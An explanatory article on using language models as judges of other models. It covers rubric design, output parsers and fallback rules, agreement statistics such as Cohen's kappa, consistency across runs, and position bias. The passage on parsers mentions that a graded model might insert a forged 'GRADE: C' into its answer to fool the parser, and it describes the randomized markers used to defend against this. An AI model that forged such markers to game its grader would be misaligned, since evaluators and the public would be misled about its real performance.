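# Language models as judges of other models: errors, shared lineage and verdict records

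## What a model judge does and how it is instructed

A model judge is a large language model that grades the output of another language model. Researchers usually call the method "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives a prompt containing grading instructions, a question and the graded model's answer. Software then converts the judge's reply into a verdict, which may be a label such as correct or incorrect, a score, or a choice between two answers. Many of the percentages and rankings that developers publish about their models come from combining such verdicts over hundreds or thousands of items.

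*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes one grading in full. Two chatbots answered a primary-school arithmetic question about the total price of five copies of a $20 novel, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. "Assistant A" answered $115 and "Assistant B" answered $295. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, received the question and both answers with a fixed instruction to act impartially, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, explain its decision briefly, and end with A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. GPT-4 wrote that B was right and A was wrong. It calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295 instead of $280, and gave the verdict B.

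A parser, a few lines of code that search the output for the bracketed letter, records the B as a win for Assistant B and ignores the rest of the output. The benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, so if no comparison ends in a tie, one first-turn verdict moves a chatbot's win rate against a given opponent by 1.25 percentage points.

The correct total is $280, and GPT-4 gave that answer when asked only the question. When it was also shown a wrong sum, it repeated that sum. A reader can't detect this error from the final win rate.

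*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes judging as a measurement pipeline. The reported score depends on the graded answers, but also on the choice of items, the judge, the prompt wording, the judge's sampling settings, the output parser and the method of combining verdicts. Changing any of these can change the score even if the graded answers stay the same.

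### Why judges came into use, and where they grade now

In 2023 the standard benchmarks were mostly closed questions with short answers that a program could check, which were no longer adequate for evaluating chatbots. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on good conversations. Users could notice the difference between the two, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, were close, at 47.0 and 52.1. When GPT-4 graded their open-ended answers out of ten, they scored 2.61 and 6.39.

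Human raters could measure it too, but they are slow and expensive. Metrics that count overlapping words need a reference text and work badly on open questions. So the researchers tried GPT-4 in place of human raters and compared its verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level raters on MT-Bench and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. The method gained credibility because GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, excluding ties, which is about as often as people agreed with each other.

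Much of what the public reads about AI models now depends on language models acting as judges. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, combines nine evaluations into one index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a combined 45% of the weight to four evaluations that a language model grades at least in part. The judge's task varies. In HLE-Diamond, one of the four, the judge only decides whether two short answers are equivalent. In GDP.pdf, judges apply 1,275 written criteria to 100 tasks based on long professional documents. In AA-Briefcase, they compare business deliverables and pick the one with the deeper analysis or the better presentation. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, where the judge is still GPT-4.1, a model several generations old.

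Safety evaluations rely on model judges because much of what they test has no single right answer. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, includes a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. The judge marks a response correct if it challenges the user's false belief and incorrect if it reinforces that belief.

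Developers also use verdicts to train models. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to tools the company is now retiring, covers graders that return a number between 0 and 1 for both evaluation and fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, developers increasingly use a judge's checklist as the reward. A wrong verdict distorts a score on a leaderboard, but it does more harm in training because the model learns to repeat whatever earned it.

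### Pairwise or pointwise, with or without a reference

The first design choice is whether the judge sees two answers and picks the better one (pairwise comparison) or sees one answer and labels or scores it (pointwise grading). Pairwise comparison takes more calls to the judge, and the gap widens as models are added. Six models make 15 pairs, and judging every pair in both orders to guard against order effects takes 4,800 calls on MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions. Pointwise grading of the same answers takes 960. With 50 models, the number of pairs rises to 1,225.

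Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise grading to miss small differences between answers, and expected its absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a mild case of such a shift. After the firm upgraded the grader models behind an earlier version of its index, scores rose slightly, which it attributed to more robust grading, and the ranking stayed largely the same. Some evaluations combine pointwise and pairwise grading. In AA-Briefcase, the judges grade factual requirements pointwise, as pass or fail, and compare analysis and presentation pairwise. Artificial Analysis then converts the pass rates into artificial head-to-head matches so that all the results fit on one scale under Elo, the chess rating system.

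The next choice is whether to give the judge a reference answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions with short, closed answers, and its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, always receives the correct answer. The instructions tell the judge not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, but only to decide whether the graded model's answer matches the reference. In the paper's worked example, the reference is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))), and the graded model wrote cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). A program that compared the two strings would have marked the answer wrong. The judge rewrote the cotangents with a half-angle identity, found the expressions equal and returned "yes", which adds 0.04 percentage points to the graded model's accuracy.

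A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier, but the verdict then depends on the reference being correct. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows its instructions will mark a correct answer as wrong. After two rounds of auditing, the benchmark's organisers still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health.

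A judge can write its own reference answer if none exists. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, grading each twice with the order of the chatbots' answers swapped. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and its solution was then added to the grading prompt as the reference. Twenty gradings is a very small sample, but the drop from 14 to 3 is hard to attribute to chance. The method can help only when the judge can solve the problem itself.

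### One overall question or many checks

A judge can answer one broad question ("Are the claims accurate?") or work through a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) measured the difference at Indeed, the job-search company, where judges check texts that a language model has written about job seekers. With the prompt that splits the task into steps, the judge first extracts each claim about the candidate. It then looks for evidence in the résumé and labels the claim verified, fabricated or not found. Finally, it combines the labels and fails the text if any claim is fabricated.

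In a made-up example, a text says that a candidate has five years of Python experience, led a team of twelve and holds a cloud certificate. The résumé supports the first and last claims but doesn't mention leadership, so the verdict is NO. For a very similar text, the example reply to the single broad question is "Yes. The claims appear consistent with the resume."

Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human labels on about 476 samples per rubric:

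| Rubric | One overall question | Split into checks |
|---|---|---|
| Are any claims attributed to the candidate? | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Are the attributed claims accurate? | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Are the listed skills relevant? | 79.2% | 89.2% |
| Does the text avoid overpromising? | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Are the job details accurate? | 95.6% | 82.1% |
| Is the text logically plausible? | 100% | 91.4% |

Roughly 36 more verdicts matched the human label on attribution accuracy, roughly 48 more on skill relevancy, and one more on overpromising. Splitting the question helped most where the judge had to search for evidence, which makes sense because a broad question lets it answer without searching.

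The last two rows show drops instead. Qi and colleagues attribute them to outdated labels, because the new checks were stricter than the annotators' standard and a later review confirmed 67 samples with outdated labels. That may well be the main cause, but it may not be the only one, since the two drops amount to about 105 verdicts. The data are private, and the comparison covers one judge at one company.

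The table is also hard to interpret because a split prompt is longer and more explicit than a broad question. For instance, it tells the judge what to do when a text contains no claims. Any benefit could therefore come from the splitting or from the extra content.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested separately how the rubric, its layout and the choice of judge affect verdicts. At Microsoft, they built twelve synthetic cloud-computing environments with known security problems and wrote 24 correct and 48 flawed reports about them. They used the same reports in every test. With six hand-written checks, the judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports when the checks were laid out as a checklist and 97.9% when they were a single paragraph. With twelve checks written by a language model, it passed 4.2% of the correct reports in either layout. It rejected every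 flawed report with both rubrics. Swapping the judge among three Claude models changed these figures by about four percentage points at most.

So in this setting, the judges' strictness came almost entirely from what the checks required. Judges using the model-written checks failed good reports for leaving out things nobody had requested, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Without checks, the judges were too lenient. One passed every report that had missed a real security problem, because its prompt didn't mention completeness.

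The rule for combining checks mattered as well. Asgari and colleagues normally required an answer to pass every check, so small error rates compound. If each of ten checks independently fails 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers pass all ten. For one model-written rubric, allowing a single failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. On RAGTruth, a public dataset with human labels, the judge passed 41% of the responses that annotators had accepted when it applied ten general faithfulness checks separately, and 75% when it read the same checks as one paragraph. Layout did matter there, apparently because the judge no longer rejected an otherwise faithful answer over one borderline inference.

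Asking a model to improve the hand-written rubric made it worse. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus, it passed only 5.6% of correct reports in one run and 11.1% in another, down from 97.2%, mostly because the reviewer kept adding requirements. A single revision informed by 36 labelled reports raised the model-written rubric's pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to above 80%. All the judges and rubric reviewers came from one family of models, and the researchers wrote their own rubric knowing which flaws they had planted, so the difference between the rubrics is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Still, these results are a good reason to reread the checklist before replacing a checklist judge that seems too harsh or too lenient.

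### Reasons, output format and temperature

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so an explanation must come before the verdict to influence it rather than only justify it. Zheng and colleagues put the explanation first, as do Inspect's default instructions. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, includes both a judge that states its preference with no explanation and one that writes its own reference answer and analyses both responses before it decides.

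A prompt can easily leave unspecified whether the judge should give its reasoning before its verdict. The shortened prompt that Qi and colleagues publish ends with a request for the final answer and the analysis as JSON, a structured data format, but doesn't specify which comes first. Even a judge that reasons first can make mistakes. In many of the mathematics gradings where GPT-4 solved the problem before comparing, it copied the mistake in the answers it was grading.

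A program has to be able to read the judge's output. MT-Bench uses the bracketed letter, and Inspect's judge ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses structured decoding, which forces the output into named fields for the extracted answer, the reasoning, a yes or no, and a confidence figure. The judge copies out that figure, which is the graded model's confidence in its own answer, not the judge's confidence in its verdict.

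Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the likeliest word, which reduces variation between runs but doesn't always remove it. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 for single verdicts and 0.7 when they wanted several differing votes from the same judge. Many evaluators never set the temperature. By default, Inspect leaves the judge on its provider's settings, often a temperature of 1.0 with no fixed random seed, and UK AISI warns that grades on borderline answers can then change from run to run. Some judges also don't let evaluators choose the temperature. The o3-mini judge of *Humanity's Last Exam* accepts only 1.0, and Inspect drops the temperature setting whenever an OpenAI model is reasoning.

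### Parsers and fallback rules

Extracting a verdict from free text can be difficult. A judge may mention "GRADE: C" while reasoning and then decide on "GRADE: I", or the graded model may have written "GRADE: C" into its own answer so that the parser would pick it up. Inspect's parser therefore takes the last grade in the output. Inspect's default prompts also surround the graded answer with markers that contain a new random code for each request, so that an answer with a forged marker cannot pass for part of the instructions. Because the codes change, no two prompts are identical, and a second grading of the same log may not reproduce the first exactly.

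When a judge's output contains no readable verdict, a fallback rule determines how the answer is scored. Suppose a judge passes 70 of 100 answers, fails 25 and gives no readable verdict on 5. The score is 73.7% if the evaluator drops those 5, 70% if they count as failures and 75% if they count as passes. Many published comparisons between models depend on differences smaller than this five-point range. Inspect drops answers that have no readable verdict, and keeps the judge's output with a note that grading failed.

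Other rules affect scores silently. In an experiment where two judges debated over several rounds, Yang and colleagues' software recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. The final verdicts were up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the first-round ones. But the software had not stored the raw outputs or flagged failed parsing, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from repairing bad first-round votes. They reported this and did not claim an effect. UK AISI documents a smaller problem in Inspect, which by default gives a score of zero when a custom grader returns the word "pass", because it does not recognise the word.

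The judge prompt in *Humanity's Last Exam* requires the judge to enter 100 for confidence if a response states none. The benchmark calculates overconfidence from these entries, so a model that states no confidence counts as completely certain.

### Human labels, sensitivity, specificity and lineage

To find out how good a judge is, someone has to grade the same items by other means. Usually that means a human label, a person's judgment of the same answer. Human labels can be wrong or out of date, as the Indeed data show, but they are the usual standard. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers from one model, and a judge has graded them too:

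| | Human label: good | Human label: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The published score would be 64%, while the true score is 60%. The gap is small only because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If the same judge graded a better model, with 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, it would pass 72 of the good and 5 of the bad. The published score would then be 77%, below the true 80%, and a real improvement of 20 points would appear as 13.

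A single accuracy figure hides the difference between how well a judge recognises good work and how well it catches flaws. In Asgari and colleagues' study, a model-written rubric had a sensitivity of 5.6% and a specificity of 98.6%, so it missed almost all good work. It would still be 89% accurate on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% accurate on a balanced set, which is about chance. Asgari and colleagues report the two rates separately because test sets for judges often consist mainly of planted flaws.

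Either rate can differ between graded models, and one reason is lineage, meaning how the judge and the graded model are related. They may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may be a fine-tuned version of the other or have been trained on text the other wrote. Close relations are common. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, o3-mini judged its own answers and came top of the paper's table, though the short answers and fixed reference probably left little room for favouritism. In Inspect, the model under evaluation grades itself if the user names no judge. Artificial Analysis tries to limit the problem in AA-Briefcase by drawing each judge from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model from any of those companies is still graded by a model from its own company about a third of the time.

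## Agreement, consistency and correctness

Developers often call a judge "reliable" based on one percentage, which may measure agreement, consistency or correctness. Agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches a human label. Consistency is the share on which the judge repeats its verdict when it regrades an identical input. Correctness is the share on which the verdict matches an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as an arithmetic result or a program's output.

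Agreement, consistency and correctness can differ widely, as they do for a judge that always picks the first of two answers. This judge is perfectly consistent, though it never reads the answers. Suppose it grades 100 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. If the right solution comes first in 50 pairs, the judge is correct 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss. If human raters preferred the more polished solution, and that one came first in 60 pairs, the judge would agree with them 60% of the time. If the test's builder had put the right solution first in 80 pairs, the same judge would be correct 80% of the time.

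### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between two raters, and pₑ is the agreement they would reach if each assigned labels in their own observed proportions but ignored the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

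Of the 100 labelled answers in the previous section, the judge passed 64, people labelled 60 as good, and the two matched on 84, so pₒ is 0.84. By chance, they would both call an answer good in 0.64 × 0.60 = 38.4% of cases and bad in 0.36 × 0.40 = 14.4%, so pₑ is 0.528. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66, so the agreement is about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

Kappa is zero for a judge that always picks the first answer, even when its raw agreement with the correct labels is high. If the right solution comes first in 80 of 100 pairs, the observed agreement pₒ is 0.80, but the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is also 1 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.80.

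The correction for chance can also give a good judge a low score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this with RewardBench, a test set in which each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The standard loader for this kind of grading always puts the chosen answer first. Every human label is then "first", so the agreement expected by chance equals the judge's share of "first" verdicts, which is also its observed agreement. As a result, kappa was zero for every judge, while a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100% on raw agreement. After the researchers shuffled the order within each pair, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. A judge's kappa therefore depends on the mix of labels in the test set.

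### Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.5

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer human experts preferred, and 350 from JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied another 2,981 pairs. All the judges ran at temperature zero with one prompt template, and the researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so the same models might do better in normal use. Seven of the judges show the range of results:

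| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: agreement | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: agreement | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 94.0% | 0.879 |
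| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 88.3% | 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 92.0% | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, kappa is 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which counts toward raw agreement as if it were skill, but chance explains only part of the gap.

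The paper's raw agreement excludes every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't state whether kappa excludes them too, but it puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which fits three possible outcomes (first, second or tie). At that chance level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.774. If kappa also excluded ties, chance would be about one half and kappa about 0.70. The reported kappa is 0.511, which corresponds to agreement on only 67% of pairs if chance is one third.

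The most likely explanation is that kappa is calculated with the ties included and raw agreement with them left out. For example, people might compare 100 pairs of answers, preferring the first answer in 40, preferring the second in 40 and declaring 20 ties. A judge that never declares a tie chooses each answer half the time and matches people on 68 of the 80 decided pairs. Its raw agreement is 85% without the ties and 68% with them. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.47, close to what most of the 21 judges scored. In this example, including the ties accounts for 17 of the 38 points between 85% and 0.47, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 21.

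RewardBench is a useful comparison because its pairs have no human ties. With two equally common labels, kappa should be twice the agreement rate, minus one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this formula gives 0.912, compared with a reported kappa of 0.898. The formula comes within about 0.04 of the reported kappa for all 21 judges, so chance correction explains nearly all of the gap between agreement and kappa on RewardBench.

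Balanced labels lower the agreement expected by chance, and a third possible label lowers it further. Norman and colleagues argue instead that balanced labels raise it, and that this is why the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is largest on MT-Bench. If both figures covered the same items, chance correction would reduce a given level of raw agreement less on MT-Bench than on RewardBench.

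The lower figure is informative because a judge that misses ties does disagree with people. But failing to recognise two equally good answers is a different fault from agreeing by luck, and a developer would fix it differently, perhaps by changing the instructions on when to declare a tie. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but that figure also excluded ties. Anyone comparing such percentages needs to know which items they cover.

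### How the benchmark changes the ranking

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, the largest drop in the study. MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is noise. The kappas span only 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench. Neighbours in the MT-Bench ranking differ by about 0.6 points on average, while the standard error of a single judge's kappa is, by a rough calculation, about 1.4 points. Comparisons between judges are more precise than this suggests because all the judges graded the same pairs, but many of the MT-Bench ranks still mean little.

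Noise can't explain Llama's fall, however. Its agreement with the labels drops from 84.1% on MT-Bench to 66.4% on JudgeBench, where guessing would get about 50%, probably because matching people's preferences and recognising a correct solution are different skills. A developer who chose between Llama and GPT-5.4 by their MT-Bench kappas would narrowly favour Llama, although GPT-5.4 finds the correct answer about 15 percentage points more often on JudgeBench. Progress between OpenAI models also barely shows on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, compared with 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

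### Consistency on repetition

To measure consistency, Norman and colleagues had 17 of the judges grade the same items three to five times, with caching disabled so that each verdict was newly generated. They treated each run as a separate rater and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two raters.

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. With every pair shown in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 percentage points. A fixed habit produces the same verdict every time, so a judge that partly resembles the always-first script would be expected to be both consistent and biased, though Norman and colleagues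 call this combination a paradox.

MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest consistency on MT-Bench, at 0.888, but it picked the correct answer in 86.8% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B. Low consistency limits correctness, because a judge that gives both verdicts on the same pair must be wrong some of the time. High consistency removes that limit but is not evidence that the verdicts are right.

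A judge may also be much less consistent at ordinary settings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. These minority verdicts were concentrated in certain questions. Their median share per question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions.

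These percentages understate how often two single runs differ. If 20% of verdicts on a pair go against the majority, two runs disagree 32% of the time, because either run can give the minority verdict. The effect on a total score is smaller, since changes in opposite directions partly cancel. A win rate over 100 such questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, by a rough calculation from Yagubyan's averages. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, but not of two whose scores are far apart.

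Setting the temperature to zero reduced the minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority also helps. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, the majority of three verdicts matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 95%. On the more unstable questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. But more votes only measure the judge's own preference more precisely, so they don't change the result for the judge that always picks the first answer.

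Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and both judges rated the answers at about 9.3 or 9.4 out of ten, so these rates are probably higher than in a typical evaluation. Both judges are also small models from one company. Yagubyan describes shuffling the two answers between repetitions but analyzes position bias as if answer A always came first. If the order did change, some of the apparent randomness may be position bias.

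### When the judge is replaced

Scores can change after months of perfect consistency when a developer retires the judge model or an evaluator upgrades to a newer one. In Yagubyan's test, the two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs, a kappa of 0.51. Even with 50 repetitions to remove most of the randomness, the verdict depended on the choice of judge for about a quarter of the pairs.

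Yang and colleagues examined replacement more systematically by running judges of different sizes and versions on four datasets. No judge was best on all four. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs (90.0%), MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM (85.7%), and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes (74.2%).

A larger judge wasn't always better. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 32-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but accuracy fell slightly on PandaLM, from 77.9% to 76.9%, and fell from 59.5% to 53.0% on 200 technical-support answers with three-level labels. Each judge was also compared with the next size or release up, using a test based only on items where exactly one of the two was right. Two of these 18 comparisons showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple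 testing, both between the smallest and second-smallest Qwen3 models. None of the MiniMax releases differed from the next by more than 2.2 percentage points.

Two judges with similar accuracy can give the same model different scores. Each may be right on 80% of items, for example, but wrong on different ones. When a published score changes after a change of judge, accuracy figures alone can't show whether the new judge is more capable, has different biases or makes errors on different questions. Regrading the old answers with the new judge at least separates the effect of the judge from any change in the graded models.

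In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn that judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. They compared judges for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two locally run models' rankings of the system's responses matched those of two commercial judges about as closely as the commercial judges' rankings matched each other. No dental hygienist had graded any of the responses. The screening can rule out an obviously unusual judge before experts spend time on it, but it can't establish that the remaining judges are right.

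### Human disagreement as a ceiling

People also disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. If 60% of experts prefer one answer and 40% the other, a judge can match a randomly chosen expert at most 60% of the time, by siding with the majority.

Evaluators estimate this ceiling by grading the human raters in the same way as the judge. For PandaLM, Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.920 for people and 0.753 for the best judge, which leaves room for improvement. On the technical-support answers, people reached only 0.562 and the best judge 0.620. That doesn't necessarily mean the judge outperformed people, because labels pooled from several people contain fewer individual slips than one person's ratings, so a judge can match them better than a single rater does. Once judges reach that level, evaluators can no longer use the dataset to tell which judge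 is best.

The ceiling also depends on how it is calculated. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians labeled language models' answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.612, but when each physician was compared with the consensus of the others, kappa was 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. It therefore looks clearly better than a physician by the pairwise figure and slightly worse by the consensus figure. The second comparison is fairer because it measures both the judge and the physician against a consensus of physicians.

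### Judgments with no answer to check

The best judges on JudgeBench match more than 95% of its labels, but those labels are for questions with a correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a harder judgment, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, using 92 pairs labelled by experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest judges on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study, both scored within the range expected from guessing.

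These percentages measure agreement, not correctness, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposal was better. The 77% estimate also applies only to selected pairs. Ten researchers first scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then discussed them with a partner and revised their scores. Before discussion, a label matched another researcher's view 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among post-discussion labels in which the researcher was strongly confident, agreement rose to 68%. The benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised agreement further. On an ordinary pair of proposals, the human ceiling would be much lower than 77%.

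From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, mistakes that more care could fix. They attribute another 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. For pairs in these last two groups, both labels may be defensible, so a judge that chooses the "wrong" one hasn't clearly made an error.

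Short review times may have added to the noise. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did do better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest setting and 60% at its highest.

At least one weakness does seem to come from the models themselves. Each proposal answers a motivating question. Under the rubric, graders should not focus on how well it answers that question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

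A low score on *TASTE* doesn't mean that a model is bad at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could design useful experiments on eight AI research tasks and draw the right conclusions from the results. It scored models by measured outcomes, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the experimental computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score.

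## Position, length, style and leniency

A judge may make systematic errors, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, preferring the longer or more heavily formatted one, or passing nearly everything it grades. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel over hundreds of items, these can put the wrong model at the top of a ranking however many questions the test contains.

### Position: tilt and flips

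To measure position bias, an evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The tilt is the share of verdicts that go to the answer shown first, minus 50%. The flip rate, or reversal rate, is the share of pairs where the judge's preferred answer changes when the order is swapped.

The tilt can be zero while the flip rate is large. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie. In 60 pairs it prefers the same answer both times. In 20 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and in the other 20 whichever comes second. The first position wins 100 of the 200 verdicts, 60 from the stable pairs and 40 from the pairs where the judge always picked the first answer, so the tilt is zero. Yet 40% of the pairs flip, and an evaluator who used only one order would get verdicts on those pairs that were determined by the order.

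Norman and colleagues found judges close to this case on MT-Bench. MiniMax M2.7 had a tilt of 2.0 percentage points but flipped on 18.1% of pairs, and GPT-5.4-mini had a tilt of 1.3 points but flipped on 13.7%. Some of these flips are random, since both judges were among the least consistent when regrading identical inputs. But their consistency scores imply that two identical runs disagree on only about 6 or 7% of pairs, so the order probably accounts for at least half of the flips.

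Some of the published tilts may be too high. Without ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the tilt, because only pairs that flip contribute to the tilt. Qwen 3 8B's tilt of 19.2 points would require a flip rate of at least 38.4%, but the reported rate is 18.9%, and the figures for eight other judges are inconsistent in the same way. All the figures would fit to within a point if the published numbers were the gap between the two positions' win shares, which is twice the tilt. In that case, Qwen's favoured position won about 60% of comparisons, not 69%.

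Flip rates also depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for the same model on one set of long texts. It reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another set. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs.

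Some judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) examines comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order of the two summaries changed the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of 908 such cases, and the one shown first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, in 273 of 329 cases.

Testing judges on identical answers can understate position bias, because identical texts are easy to recognize as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges such pairs, found a tilt score of at most 0.04 and called position bias negligible. On real MT-Bench pairs in the same study, though, declaring a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, so order still affected its verdicts.

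Yagubyan makes the opposite mistake, reporting significant position bias on 24 of 29 questions because repeated verdicts on each question were not evenly split. A judge that reliably prefers the better answer would also produce an uneven split, and only swapping the order of the answers can distinguish that preference from position bias.

### Why a flip rate above 50% can't be independent noise

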